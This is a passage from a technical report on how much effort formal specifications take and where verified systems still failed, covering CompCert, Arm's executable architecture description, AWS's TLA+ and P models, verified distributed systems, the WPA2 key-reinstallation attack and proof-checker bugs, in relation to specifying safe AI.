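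The developers call the qualification "a huge effort". AbsInt carried it out with guidance from Airbus, and neither has published the hours. Leroy's 3 person-years therefore exclude work that AbsInt had to do before an aircraft manufacturer could rely on the proof. Users also have to take precautions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants and reports that the engineers strictly avoid every CompCert extension that the proof doesn't cover.

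### Turning Arm's manual into a program

Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that CompCert would gain most from a way to check its description of assembly code against the machines that run it. Reid (2016) observed in *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* that nobody had published how CompCert's Arm model was validated. That model covers only part of an old version of the instruction set, which is reasonable because a compiler needs a description of only the instructions it generates. A proof about an operating system also needs descriptions of interrupts, page faults, memory protection and the registers that control them. Both of the seL4 faults were in this area.

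Reid worked at Arm, where a complete description already existed, but only for human readers. The manuals for two classes of processor, the A-class for phones and computers and the M-class for small embedded devices, came to more than 6,000 pages. They contained 1,570 instruction encodings, 772 control registers and over 50,000 lines of what Arm called pseudocode, an informal programming notation that explains what each instruction does. Over five years, Reid and his colleagues changed how Arm produced these manuals, so that one master text now yields both the printed documentation and a specification that a computer can execute. He reports how long this took but not how many people worked on it, so the effort in person-years can't be calculated from his report.

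Reid's group first had to work out what the pseudocode meant, because nobody had defined its grammar or types. They inferred these from examples and negotiated the doubtful cases with Arm's architects, the people who design the instruction set. They then wrote software to read and run the pseudocode. Making it conform to its own rules meant changing about 12 per cent of the lines. Arm had already reviewed the manuals extensively, and few of the errors would have misled a human reader, though any of them could prevent software from processing the text.

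Other parts of the specification had no pseudocode. In some places there was only a comment, and what these simple comments described often turned out to be surprisingly complicated. The details of the basic cycle, in which a processor fetches an instruction, executes it and moves on to the next, were scattered through the English text. The team had to work out, for example, what happens if a page fault occurs during the fetch.

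The difficulty of specifying registers surprised Reid most. Most fields in a control register hold the last value a program wrote to them, or never change. But 68 fields in the A-class description each have their own behavior. One may count down on every clock cycle, and another may ignore a write because of how a different register is set. The team had to write code for each of these fields from the English description, and made many mistakes.

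Running the specification required 8,190 lines of supporting code, bringing the total to about 58,500 lines. That is about fourteen times the length of the semantics of all ten languages in the early CompCert. The specification still leaves out debugging features and the rules for how several processors share memory.

### Running the specification through the processor's own tests

Arm checks every new processor with its Architecture Validation Suite. For 64-bit A-class processors, the suite contains over 11,000 test programs, which execute more than 2.5 billion instructions in total. The M-class suite has over 3,500 programs. Each program prints whether it passed, so the team could run the suite on the specification as if it were a chip. They also had to reproduce the test equipment that triggers interrupts and memory faults on request. At first, their software ran a few hundred instructions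 per second, so the A-class suite would have taken months. They raised the speed to 5,000 instructions per second, which cut the time to about six days.

By 2016 the specification passed every test of ordinary instructions for both classes of processor and every system-level test for the M-class. On the A-class, it passed 99 per cent of the memory tests and 98 per cent of the tests for switching between 32-bit and 64-bit programs. These results exclude the tests for debugging and for multiple processors, which make up almost half of the suite.

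A failed test did not always mean the specification was wrong. In one case, the pseudocode and the English text of the manual disagreed. Arm's simulator followed the English, and someone had changed the test to match the simulator. The architects ruled that the pseudocode was right, so the team corrected the English, the simulator and the test. Other tests relied on details that every existing chip shared but the architecture does not guarantee. When the team measured which lines of the specification the tests exercised, they found a floating-point test that never produced a negative zero.

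The team also ran random sequences of instructions on both the specification and the simulator, which exposed an error in an M-class instruction that reports whether a program may access a given address. They used a model checker to compare the instruction descriptions with the circuit designs of five processors under development. This found no error in the published specification, but it showed that Reid's group had misunderstood one of its rules. Arm's engineers made each correction in the master text, so everyone who used the manual benefited.

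### Twelve errors after the tests had passed

Tests of this kind check that a processor behaves correctly in particular situations, but they are much less suited to showing that something can never happen. The new M-class design was meant to keep secure data away from ordinary programs under every sequence of instructions.

Reid's group began with a limited check of whether secure data could leak from an M-class processor's floating-point registers during an interrupt. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves and clears the ordinary registers, but to save time it leaves the floating-point registers until the interrupt handler needs them. The group ran the specification through every combination of starting mode, final mode and floating-point use, recorded which values influenced which others, and searched the record for leaks. This kind of analysis uncovered places where the specification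 did not match what the architects intended. It also uncovered possible attacks that the architects had not considered, so the intended behavior had to change too.

The next step was to prove general properties. Reid (2017), in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, explains that specifications like Arm's are good at describing behaviour but bad at stating what must not happen, so an extension could break a fundamental property without anybody noticing. He collected the sentences in the manual's English prose that state such properties about security and interrupts, and wrote them as a second, more abstract specification. Processor designers with no training in formal methods had to be able to review it. It also had to be independent of the pseudocode, because checking one against the other would not reveal a misunderstanding present in both.

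Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, reports that checking the M-class specification against these properties turned up twelve bugs, two of them security bugs. Arm has fixed them all. The specification had about 9,900 lines in 2016, excluding supporting code, so this is roughly one bug per 800 lines. It had already passed all the tests the team ran on it. The true number of bugs was probably higher, because the method can only find violations of properties someone has written down.

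### The need for something to check against

Both projects validated their specifications by comparing them with things that already existed. C had a published standard, several independent compilers and a vast body of working programs before Leroy began writing Clight. Arm had chips, a simulator, a test suite and architects who could decide which of two conflicting texts was right. Both projects' figures leave out much of the work behind this validation, because other people had already done it for other reasons. Reid cites an estimate that testing takes more than 80 per cent of the engineering effort in designing a new processor.

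The faults that survived longest were ones that these comparisons could not easily detect. CompCert's incomplete lists of overwritten registers had no visible effect on any compiled program, so running more programs would not have exposed them. In Arm's case, no chip or test suite embodied the rule that secure data must stay secret. Its only sources were some sentences in a manual and the judgement of the people who wrote them. The distinction matters for AI because a world model would describe something that exists and people can observe, while a safety specification would be much more like Arm's security rule.

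Reid's group also specified the new M-class security features before they were built, using its tools to help design them. Arm's test writers could not extend the official suite until the specification was ready, and the old tests did not work because the new design was not fully compatible with the previous one. The team made a temporary version of the specification with the old memory protection restored, so that they could run the old tests on everything else. They had to write temporary tests for the new security features themselves.

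## Amazon Web Services: design models of a few hundred lines

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, use specifications to find faults in designs, as Reid's group did with Arm's new security features. They have done this since 2011 for distributed systems, whose parts run on many machines and communicate by sending messages. The AWS specifications are usually a few hundred lines long, and some engineers wrote a useful one within three weeks of starting to learn the specification language. They take so little effort mainly because they cover much less than seL4's specification does.

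### What a TLA+ specification contains

The early AWS specifications are in TLA+, a language that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed. As Lamport explains in *A High-Level View of TLA+*, a TLA+ model treats an execution as a sequence of states. An initial condition defines the possible starting states, and a next-state relation defines how the system may move from one state to the next. The person writing the model then states properties that every permitted execution should have.

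Two-phase commit is a small example. Several databases have to carry out a transaction together or abandon it together. Each has a resource manager, and a single transaction manager collects their votes and announces the decision. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe the protocol with four variables: the state of each resource manager, the state tm of the transaction manager, the set "ready" of resource managers that have voted to go ahead, and the set msgs of messages sent so far. At the start every resource manager is "working", tm is "init" and both sets are empty. With the names simplified and a prime marking a variable's value after the step, the permitted steps are:

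- Prepare(r): if state[r] = "working", then state′[r] = "prepared" and msgs′ = msgs ∪ {"r is prepared"}.
- Receive(r): if tm = "init" and "r is prepared" is in msgs, then ready′ = ready ∪ {r}.
- Commit: if tm = "init" and ready contains every resource manager, then tm′ = "done" and msgs′ = msgs ∪ {"commit"}.
- Abort: if tm = "init", then tm′ = "done" and msgs′ = msgs ∪ {"abort"}.
- Obey(r): if "commit" is in msgs, then state′[r] = "committed"; if "abort" is in msgs, then state′[r] = "aborted".

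The property is an invariant: no two resource managers r1 and r2 ever have state[r1] = "aborted" and state[r2] = "committed".

To check the specification, the user chooses a number of resource managers and runs TLC, the TLA+ model checker. TLC starts from the initial state, tries every permitted step, and tests the invariant in each new state it reaches. If the condition tm = "init" were missing from Commit, the transaction manager could announce an abort and then a commit. With two resource managers, the shortest trace that breaks the invariant has eight steps: both resource managers prepare, the transaction manager receives both votes, it makes both announcements, and each resource manager acts on a different one. With only one resource manager, TLC would find no violation, because breaking the invariant takes one resource manager that commits and another that aborts.

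The invariant would not catch every mistake. If the author instead forgot to require that every resource manager be ready, the transaction manager could commit before any of them had voted. The resource managers would then all commit, and because they agreed, the invariant would hold even though the vote had become pointless. Someone has to think of a further property to rule this out, as with the missing clauses in the specification of sorting.

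Invariants also cannot detect a system that does nothing. To catch this, engineers need a liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets a response", and a fairness condition, which requires the model to keep taking steps when it can. Lamport says they often leave these out because errors in which a system does something wrong are more common and harder to find.

TLA+ uses the same notation for a design and its required properties, and a line count normally includes both. In Cirstea and colleagues' text, the invariant takes two lines and the protocol more than twenty. Only those two lines would count as a safety specification in a proposal for provably safe AI, so even the small AWS line counts overstate how much text defines correct behavior.

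### Ten systems and a 35-step bug

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, report that Amazon's engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems and that seven teams were using it. Engineers from entry level up had learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some in their evenings and weekends.

Tim Rath designed the data replication between data centres and the failure recovery for DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012. He tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also wrote detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions of the design. Then he learned TLA+ and specified the design in a couple of weeks.

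Running TLC on a cluster of ten machines revealed that the system could lose data if a particular series of failures and recoveries happened between other operations. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and Rath is convinced that more reviews and testing would not have found it. A 35-step coincidence is likely enough to matter because, according to the paper, AWS engineers have seen many combinations of events at least as complicated.

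*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, lists some of the models and the length of each, excluding comments. Four are written in PlusCal, which is closer to an ordinary programming language than TLA+ is. A tool translates PlusCal into TLA+.

| System | Part of the design | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
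| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | More confidence; missed a liveness bug |
| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | 1 bug; confirmed an optimisation |

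The six models total 3,031 lines, fewer than the 4,900 of seL4's abstract specification. The shortest model exposed as many bugs as the longest, so length is a poor guide to usefulness here. The model checker, TLC, missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because the engineers had not set it to check liveness.

If "a couple of weeks" means two, Rath wrote about 2,000 lines a month while also learning the language, compared with 1,225 a month for the seL4 draft. This comparison makes TLA+ look faster to write than it is. Rath later added a feature for moving data between data centres to the same specification, and the 939 lines may include it. He also knew the design thoroughly, because it was his own and he had tried to prove it correct by hand, so he spent the two weeks mostly writing down what he had already worked out.

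Another engineer, Fan Zhang, wrote two versions of a specification for the S3 team in a couple of weeks, starting from the team's large state-machine diagrams. Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe separately specified the same algorithm in quite different styles and found the same bug, which suggests that the result didn't depend much on who wrote the model.

### Why these specifications are cheap

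Newcombe and colleagues wanted to capture the essence of a design in a few hundred lines, so they specified the algorithms at a system's core and left out nearly everything else. They also had no proofs to write, so they avoided the work on invariants that took up most of seL4's first refinement. An engineer using TLC has to state only the properties that matter, because the tool checks states one by one and needs no supporting facts. But the result covers only the size of system that TLC checked. For one part of DynamoDB, the engineers judged that size large enough to give high confidence, though they had no proof that the result held for larger systems.

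Revising a TLA+ model takes little work for the same reason. Engineers edit the model and run the checker again, whereas late changes to seL4 also required repairing proofs. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning the language and modelling an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds. He then modelled the fix his team had designed and reviewed, and TLC found a different trace in which the problem still occurred. The team proposed a stronger fix, which passed.

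The main properties were also few and undisputed, which helped. Newcombe and colleagues' example of a safety property is that the system must never have lost or corrupted any committed data. Engineers, managers and customers all want this and agree well enough on what it means. People who want to specify safe behaviour for an AI system have no comparable agreed statement to formalize.

The AWS models contain something like a small world model. They cover network and disk errors, crashes, the loss of whole data centres and actions by human operators. They also include the assumptions the design relies on, for example that a process keeps its local state unless it restarts. This description can be short because engineers already know most of the ways these components fail, and because a coarse account of each failure is enough to test the design. Neither condition holds for an AI system that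 acts in society at large.

### What the models leave out

Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the code implements the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues reply, "we do not know". They argue that the work is still worthwhile because code that faithfully follows a broken design is almost certainly broken. Programmers can also get invariants from a model and turn them into assertions, which are checks that run inside the code. But the link between design and code is still much weaker than the one between seL4's specification and its C code.

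The method also failed to cover one of the two kinds of problem that worried the engineers most. If a server pauses for a moment, its clients can time out and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. No step is a logical error, and the system still makes progress, but for customers it has effectively stopped working. TLA+ can express an upper limit on response time, but the disks, networks and operating systems that AWS runs on guarantee no such limit, so the property would be unrealistic. In 2015 the engineers knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that tools could predict this behaviour.

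TLA+ also can't express how often something happens. In Lamport's example, it can assert that every possible behaviour ends in a correct state, but not that 99 per cent of them do. This limitation matters little for a rule against losing data, but it would be a problem for any AI system whose designers could promise only a low probability of harm.

### A language that more programmers could use

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) gives a less positive account of learning TLA+ than the 2015 paper, which Marc Brooker co-wrote. Brooker and Ankush Desai report that once AWS expanded its use of formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it. They think this is because TLA+ looks like mathematics and unlike the languages programmers know. The "two to three weeks" of 2015 therefore probably describes keen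 early users better than engineers in general.

AWS has developed another language, P, since 2019. A P model consists of state machines that send each other messages, which is close to how Amazon's programmers already think about their services. The S3 team used P when they changed the service so that a program reading an object always gets the latest version. They modelled the new protocols, removed several design bugs early, and used the model checker to test risky optimisations. For the Aurora database, models in P and TLA+ helped engineers reduce a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half.

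P makes modelling more familiar but does not necessarily make the models shorter. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) report in *Specy* that three P models written by AWS teams were 177, 1,135 and 1,178 lines long. The latter two are longer than anything in the 2014 table. They also say that writing properties that stay useful from design through to production is a significant and time-consuming burden on teams, though they describe the experience behind this claim as largely anecdotal.

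Their tool, Specy, runs a model many times and infers properties from the events it produces. On a model of a transaction protocol, it found three critical properties that the developers had not written down, including that only the leading server may start a commit. Members of the team confirmed that all three were necessary. The model evidently satisfied them already, but no stated property would have caught a later change that broke them. Specific properties of a protocol are easier to overlook than a general requirement such as "never lose data", which may be easy to agree on.

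### Checking logs against the model

Like the engineers of 2015, P's users kept objecting that a company ships the implementation and not the design. In 2023 the P team built PObserve in response. According to P's documentation, engineers supply a parser that turns a service's ordinary logs into a stream of events, and PObserve sorts the events by time and checks them against the properties written in P. This shows whether the running system broke a property during the period the logs cover, but it can't rule out later violations.

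Cirstea and colleagues explain that, for TLA+, passing such a check means that at least one finite execution permitted by the specification could have produced the log. Variables the log does not record may take any value, so the less a program records, the easier it is to pass. The researchers still found discrepancies between specification and code in every program they tried, including serious bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

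The simplifications that keep a model short can make this check harder. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes an attempt at the database company MongoDB, using a 345-line TLA+ specification of how servers learn which writes a majority of them have copied. The specification has only four variables for each server and replaces the election of a leader with a step called BecomePrimaryByMagic. The script that combined the logs assumed that two servers never believe they are leader at the same time, but in the real system they can. When the engineers switched on the extra logging for the check, 120 of the 423 existing tests failed.

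After much effort, Davis and colleagues concluded that the method would take too much work to repeat for each new specification. They blame the size of the code, its complicated internal concurrency, and simplifications they had made before they knew that anyone would compare the specification with a log. In a smaller MongoDB project, they succeeded by generating test cases from the specification instead.

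He and colleagues did compare a P model with a live AWS service. They checked 11,045 production events against five properties inferred from the model, and the service violated one. The service was behaving properly, but the model was too narrow, because certain numbers that were always equal in it could differ in practice. As with Arm's failed tests, the mismatch alone did not show whether the model or the service was wrong.

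### Simulation and proof

AWS can now partly address the slowdowns that the methods in the 2015 paper could not handle. Brooker and Desai describe simulations, some built on existing TLA+ and P models, that estimate a system's behaviour under load and its response times. They still call such modelling expensive and complex, and say the tools are at an early stage.

AWS reserves proofs about code for a few components where a fault would be especially damaging. The developers of Cedar, a language for writing access policies, wrote one implementation in Dafny, proved security properties of it, and compared its results with those of the version customers use. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes a similar Dafny replacement for an older AWS authorisation engine. Like Leroy and Reid, the engineers had something to check their specification against. Before deployment, they compared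 the replacement with 10¹⁵ samples from production to make sure the specification matched what the existing system did.

Brooker and Desai call the investment in such proofs significant but don't say how many hours the proofs or any of the models took. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* comes closest to a labour figure. It reports that one full-time verification engineer and two interns, working with the developers, specified and verified 171 entry points in nine modules of a C library. The specifications were conditions on individual functions, such as having enough memory for an array, and the team wrote them in C so that developers would not have to learn another language.

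Brooker and Desai say that adoption is still difficult because the tools are hard to learn, require specialist knowledge and often lack usable interfaces. They argue that one specification can serve design, testing and monitoring, which spreads the effort of writing it across all three, and they expect language models to help engineers write specifications.

### Which projects got into the evidence

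All ten systems in the 2015 paper benefited from TLA+. The engineers who wrote it had taken up the method themselves, several without any persuasion, and applied it to fault-tolerant algorithms whose rare failures were hard to test, which are problems that suit a model checker. The paper includes no count of the engineers who tried TLA+ and gave up, or of the designs that turned out to be unsuitable, so a success rate can't be calculated.

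In their slides *TLA+ at AWS*, AWS employees Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) report that a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, but they describe the use of TLA+ as sporadic. In their account, a typical engineer has a hard problem, hears about TLA+, learns it alone in less than a week, fixes the design and moves on. They put the words "survival bias?" beside the remark about quick learning. A search for finished models also leaves out any that engineers abandoned.

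Most evidence from industry is selected in the same way. Lamport writes in *Industrial Use of TLA+* that companies rarely discuss how they engineer their products, and that he learned about Intel and Amazon because he had contacts willing to talk. Other accounts came from people who wrote to him or posted online, and nearly all are enthusiastic. They are good evidence that a capable engineer with a suitable problem can write a useful specification in weeks. They are much weaker evidence of how long it would take when the problem is fixed in advance and nobody has checked whether it suits the method, as is the case for anyone asked to specify safe behaviour for an AI system.

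## Verified distributed systems: specification errors found after the proof

Newcombe and colleagues accept that a checked TLA+ design does not guarantee correct code. Three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, address this with machine-checked proofs about a distributed system's code. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs that the proofs had missed.

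Each prototype keeps copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft, to make the copies look to users like a single server that handles one request at a time, a guarantee called linearizability. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which anyone who sees the effect of an update should also be able to see the update itself.

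### Sixteen bugs, none of them in the protocols

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, guessed where something might be missing, and tested their guesses. They built a tool that duplicates and reorders network packets and makes disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one of the three systems, they looked for it in the other two. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems.

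"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

None of the bugs found in the verified systems were in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in everyday use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocol code, and every system had at least one of these. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger than the verified prototypes and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

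The shim-layer bugs were often serious, and nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. Verdi, for example, saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. It deleted the old snapshot before the new one was on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value.

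Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed if the network behaves as described in their semantics. On that view, the theorem is correct, but the description doesn't match the network they used. Fonseca and colleagues define a specification to include assumptions about the environment, and they trace all eleven shim-layer bugs to a mismatch between that layer's behavior and the assumptions in the verified code. Their count of two specification errors out of sixteen therefore covers only errors in the required properties, not in the assumptions about the environment.

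The tool bugs could make a proof worthless. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, which reported no errors, so it missed a second message saying that the prover had crashed. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, and the build program then accepted any program, including one that asserted something false.

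### A request that may count twice

One of the two specification errors was in IronFleet. Suppose a client sends a request to add 1 to a counter at 0. The server does so, but the network loses its reply. The client cannot distinguish a lost reply from a lost request, so it sends the request again. Most users would expect the counter to end at 1. Services of this kind usually number each client's requests and ignore repeats, and IronFleet's code did discard duplicates.

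Its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues combined it with the specification of IronFleet's counter application and proved in Dafny that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

The original proof could not have exposed the gap because it establishes only refinement, B(P) ⊆ B(S), where B(P) is the set of behaviours of the program P and B(S) is the set that the specification S permits.

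Let P′ be the same program without the code that discards duplicates. B(P′) contains behaviours in which one request counts twice, but B(S) contains them too, so B(P′) ⊆ B(S) also holds. Fonseca and colleagues made this change by editing seven lines, and the verifier accepted the result.

IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug. They said they had known about the omission, that linearizability as they understood it does not include executing each request exactly once, and that the application could discard duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this. The specification therefore matched what the developers wanted but not what many users of such a system would assume, and the difference would matter a great deal if the request were a payment.

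The other error was in a small Chapar test program that uploads a photo and then a post about it. The program should have checked that anyone who sees the post can also see the photo. Instead it checked again that the post was there, so the check always succeeded.

Neither error made the existing servers misbehave. A verified program can violate an intended property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools fail to catch it. Fonseca and colleagues think this redundancy helps explain why they found no protocol bugs. It also means that a weak specification can go unnoticed as long as the programmers implement the intended behavior anyway.

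### Two proofs about Wi-Fi and the property between them

Implementations of WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, did not supply what the specifications had left out. A laptop joining such a network exchanges four messages with the access point, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key, and then encrypts its traffic with that key.

Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes separate proofs for the handshake and the encryption. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with messages or replays them. Other proofs show that the encryption is secure as long as the sender never reuses a nonce, the number it combines with the key to encrypt each packet.

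The condition about nonces is essential. In the encryption modes concerned, the sender computes a stream of bits k(n) from the key and the nonce n, and combines it with the message m by exclusive-or to get the encrypted packet c = m ⊕ k(n). If two packets use the same nonce, then

- c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The key has dropped out, and anyone who can guess one message can read the other.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to make nonces repeat. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message of the handshake. If the fourth message does not arrive, the access point sends the third again. An attacker who blocks the fourth message can therefore make the laptop install the same key again, which resets its nonces.

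The attack does not contradict either proof. The key is still secret, as the 2005 analysis established, and the encryption proofs don't apply because the attack violates their condition. The missing property was that a device never reinstalls a key it is already using. Relying on the encryption proofs required proving this property of the handshake, but each group of researchers had analysed only its own stage.

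That property takes one line to state, but checking it requires a model that includes the handshake, its retransmissions, the nonces and the encryption together. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presented the first model detailed enough to detect the attacks, and gave the first security argument for the patched protocol. The analysis took about 12 person-months, and the researchers spent much of that time working out the meaning of the standard, which is more than 3,000 pages long.

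### Changing the program or the specification

The seven-line change to IronFleet suggests a general test, which is to damage the program and see whether the proof still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that does this by altering conditions, blocking updates and deleting statements at random. With it they again found ways to disable IronFleet's duplicate removal, after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts depending on the function. The search was slow because IronFleet describes the protocol at two levels, and a change passed only if the tool happened to make a matching change at both.

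*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, describes a tool that makes small changes to the specification, one at a time, such as replacing "≤" with "<", and leaves the program as it is. The tool discards changes that only weaken the specification and reruns the proof with each of the others. If the proof succeeds with a more demanding specification, the program does something that the original specification does not require. A person must then decide whether the omission was deliberate. Of the 61 surviving changes in their experiments, the researchers judged 13 to be false alarms.

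They also used two simpler techniques. One is a quick automatic check for results that the specification leaves unconstrained or doesn't relate to the input. This would have caught the first attempt at specifying a sort, which never mentioned the input. In the other, a person chooses an input and output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the pair.

Goldweber and colleagues used these techniques to find ten specification errors in six verified codebases, with at least one in each, and the developers confirmed all ten. Two were in an encryption library from AWS. The library's specification for `Encrypt` constrained only part of the result, so a function that always returned a single zero byte would also have passed verification.

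Three more specification errors were in a proof about QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on the next block of a blockchain when some participants are malicious. The specification of what malicious participants could do wrongly prevented them from forwarding certain signed data, and two other mistakes allowed participants to send signatures they could not have had. The mistakes hid one another. When the researchers removed the wrong restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed an example that violated the safety property. A world model for an AI system could similarly hide a danger by ruling out an action that the system can take.

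Finding the specification errors took modest effort. For a verified file server, the researchers went from a first look at the code to a confirmed error in one to two hours. Writing a full set of test cases for a specification took them from a few hours to several days, although they had no special knowledge of the systems. They found ten errors, but this count does not show how many remain.

### What Amazon's coverage study measured

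Rerunning a proof after every change takes a lot of computation. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes a way to get similar information from a single run. It defines part of a program or specification as "covered" if some change to it could make the proof fail.

Dafny, the language they studied, hands its proofs to an automatic solver. To prove a goal G from facts F₁, …, Fₙ, the solver shows that F₁, …, Fₙ and "not G" cannot all be true. Tomb and Joshi attach a label to each fact and goal, and the solver returns the labels it needed to reach the contradiction. Anything missing from that list is uncovered, and the meaning depends on what it is:

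- if a goal is uncovered, the facts already contradict one another, so the proof is vacuous and would have succeeded for any goal;
- if an assumption is uncovered, the proof did not need it;
- if a program statement is uncovered, either the specification does not constrain it or the program can never reach it.

One of their examples is a search function whose specification promises a position strictly between two given positions. If the two are adjacent, no such position exists, and Dafny then proves that an element of the list [42, 43] equals 45. Goldweber and colleagues also cite a verified smart contract, used by the company Notional Finance, that allowed the same money to be spent twice because part of its specification was vacuous.

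Tomb and Joshi ran their analysis on about 22,800 proof goals from four Dafny codebases, including AWS's encryption library, and it produced 707 warnings. About three quarters pointed to unnecessary assumptions or intermediate assertions. Another 31 came from deliberate proofs by contradiction, and 17 from places where programmers had told Dafny to skip a difficult proof. The most serious finding, which accounted for 69 warnings in one codebase, was that the background axioms Dafny adds to every program contradicted one another.

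The analysis increased total verification time by 20 to 73 per cent, depending on the codebase, though the median goal took at most 6 per cent longer. The number of failed proofs rose from 6 to 28. An older method tries to prove a falsehood at many points in the program. On the one codebase where the researchers could compare the two methods, the older one took longer and gave 2,897 warnings, while the new analysis gave 78.

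These counts provide little evidence about how often specifications are too weak, because they cover warnings about contradictions and redundant text. Dafny highlights unconstrained program statements in the source code, but Tomb and Joshi do not report how many there were.

Full coverage would not prove that a specification is strong enough. In a correct sorting program, each statement that moves an element affects the order, so changing any of these statements could break the proof even under a weak specification that requires only an ordered result. The analysis would therefore count them all as covered. The solver may also list facts that were unnecessary for the proof, which can hide a gap.

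The method compares a program with its specification, so it cannot find a requirement missing from both. It could detect IronFleet's omission because the programmers had written code to discard duplicates. If they had forgotten that too, there would have been no unconstrained code to find.

### Bugs reported in 2026, and where they were

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. This theorem alone would hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, but the project also proves facts about the compression format.

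The blogger had an AI agent run the library on more than 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. It also found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if its header gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, because nobody had verified the code that reads archive headers. The agent checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so its results are weaker evidence that the specification is right.

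In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues found that the critical tool bugs were all outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. Lean's bugs in 2026 were more central. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a fix on 22 July closed a hole in the kernel, the core program that checks each proof. A malicious program could use the hole to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Six days later Lean fixed another such hole, which could also get past the recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated another bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as correct.

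An honest author is unlikely to trigger the two kernel bugs by accident, because exploiting them takes a program written to deceive the checker. The bugs matter more if whoever supplies the proof has a reason to cheat.

The table below sorts these errors, and those in seL4, CompCert and Arm's processor description, by location.

| Location | Bugs in the 2017 study | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Required properties | 2 | WPA2's repeated nonces; `Encrypt` in AWS's library |
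| Description of the surroundings | Counted under unverified code | seL4's cache operations; CompCert's PowerPC instructions; Arm's M-class description; QBFT's malicious participants |
| Unverified code | 11 | CompCert's printing stage; lean-zip's archive reader; Lean's runtime |
| Verification tools | 3 | Dafny's axioms; Lean's kernel |

Nobody has sampled verified software in a way that would give a rate for each row. As the nearest available evidence, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, from Proofs and Intuitions, reports that randomly generated tests flagged about 10 per cent of the published, human-written specifications it checked in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. The figure comes from the researchers' own announcement, and benchmark problems are much smaller than a kernel or a database.

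Verifying more of a system can reduce the errors in its unverified code. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three distributed systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in it. A second, independent proof checker gives some protection against faults in the first, although Lean's developers warn that a single proof could exploit different bugs in both. Neither remedy helps with a property that nobody has stated. It took 12 years to discover that the proof about the WPA2 handshake left out something the encryption needed.

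## Statutes and traffic rules written as formal rules

Legislators have already stated the requirements in statutes and traffic regulations, but in ordinary language. Several groups have translated such texts into formal rules. Their work is the closest to writing a safety specification for AI, because it deals with how people should behave or be treated, and no chip or existing program defines the right answer.

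### Fifty pages of nationality law

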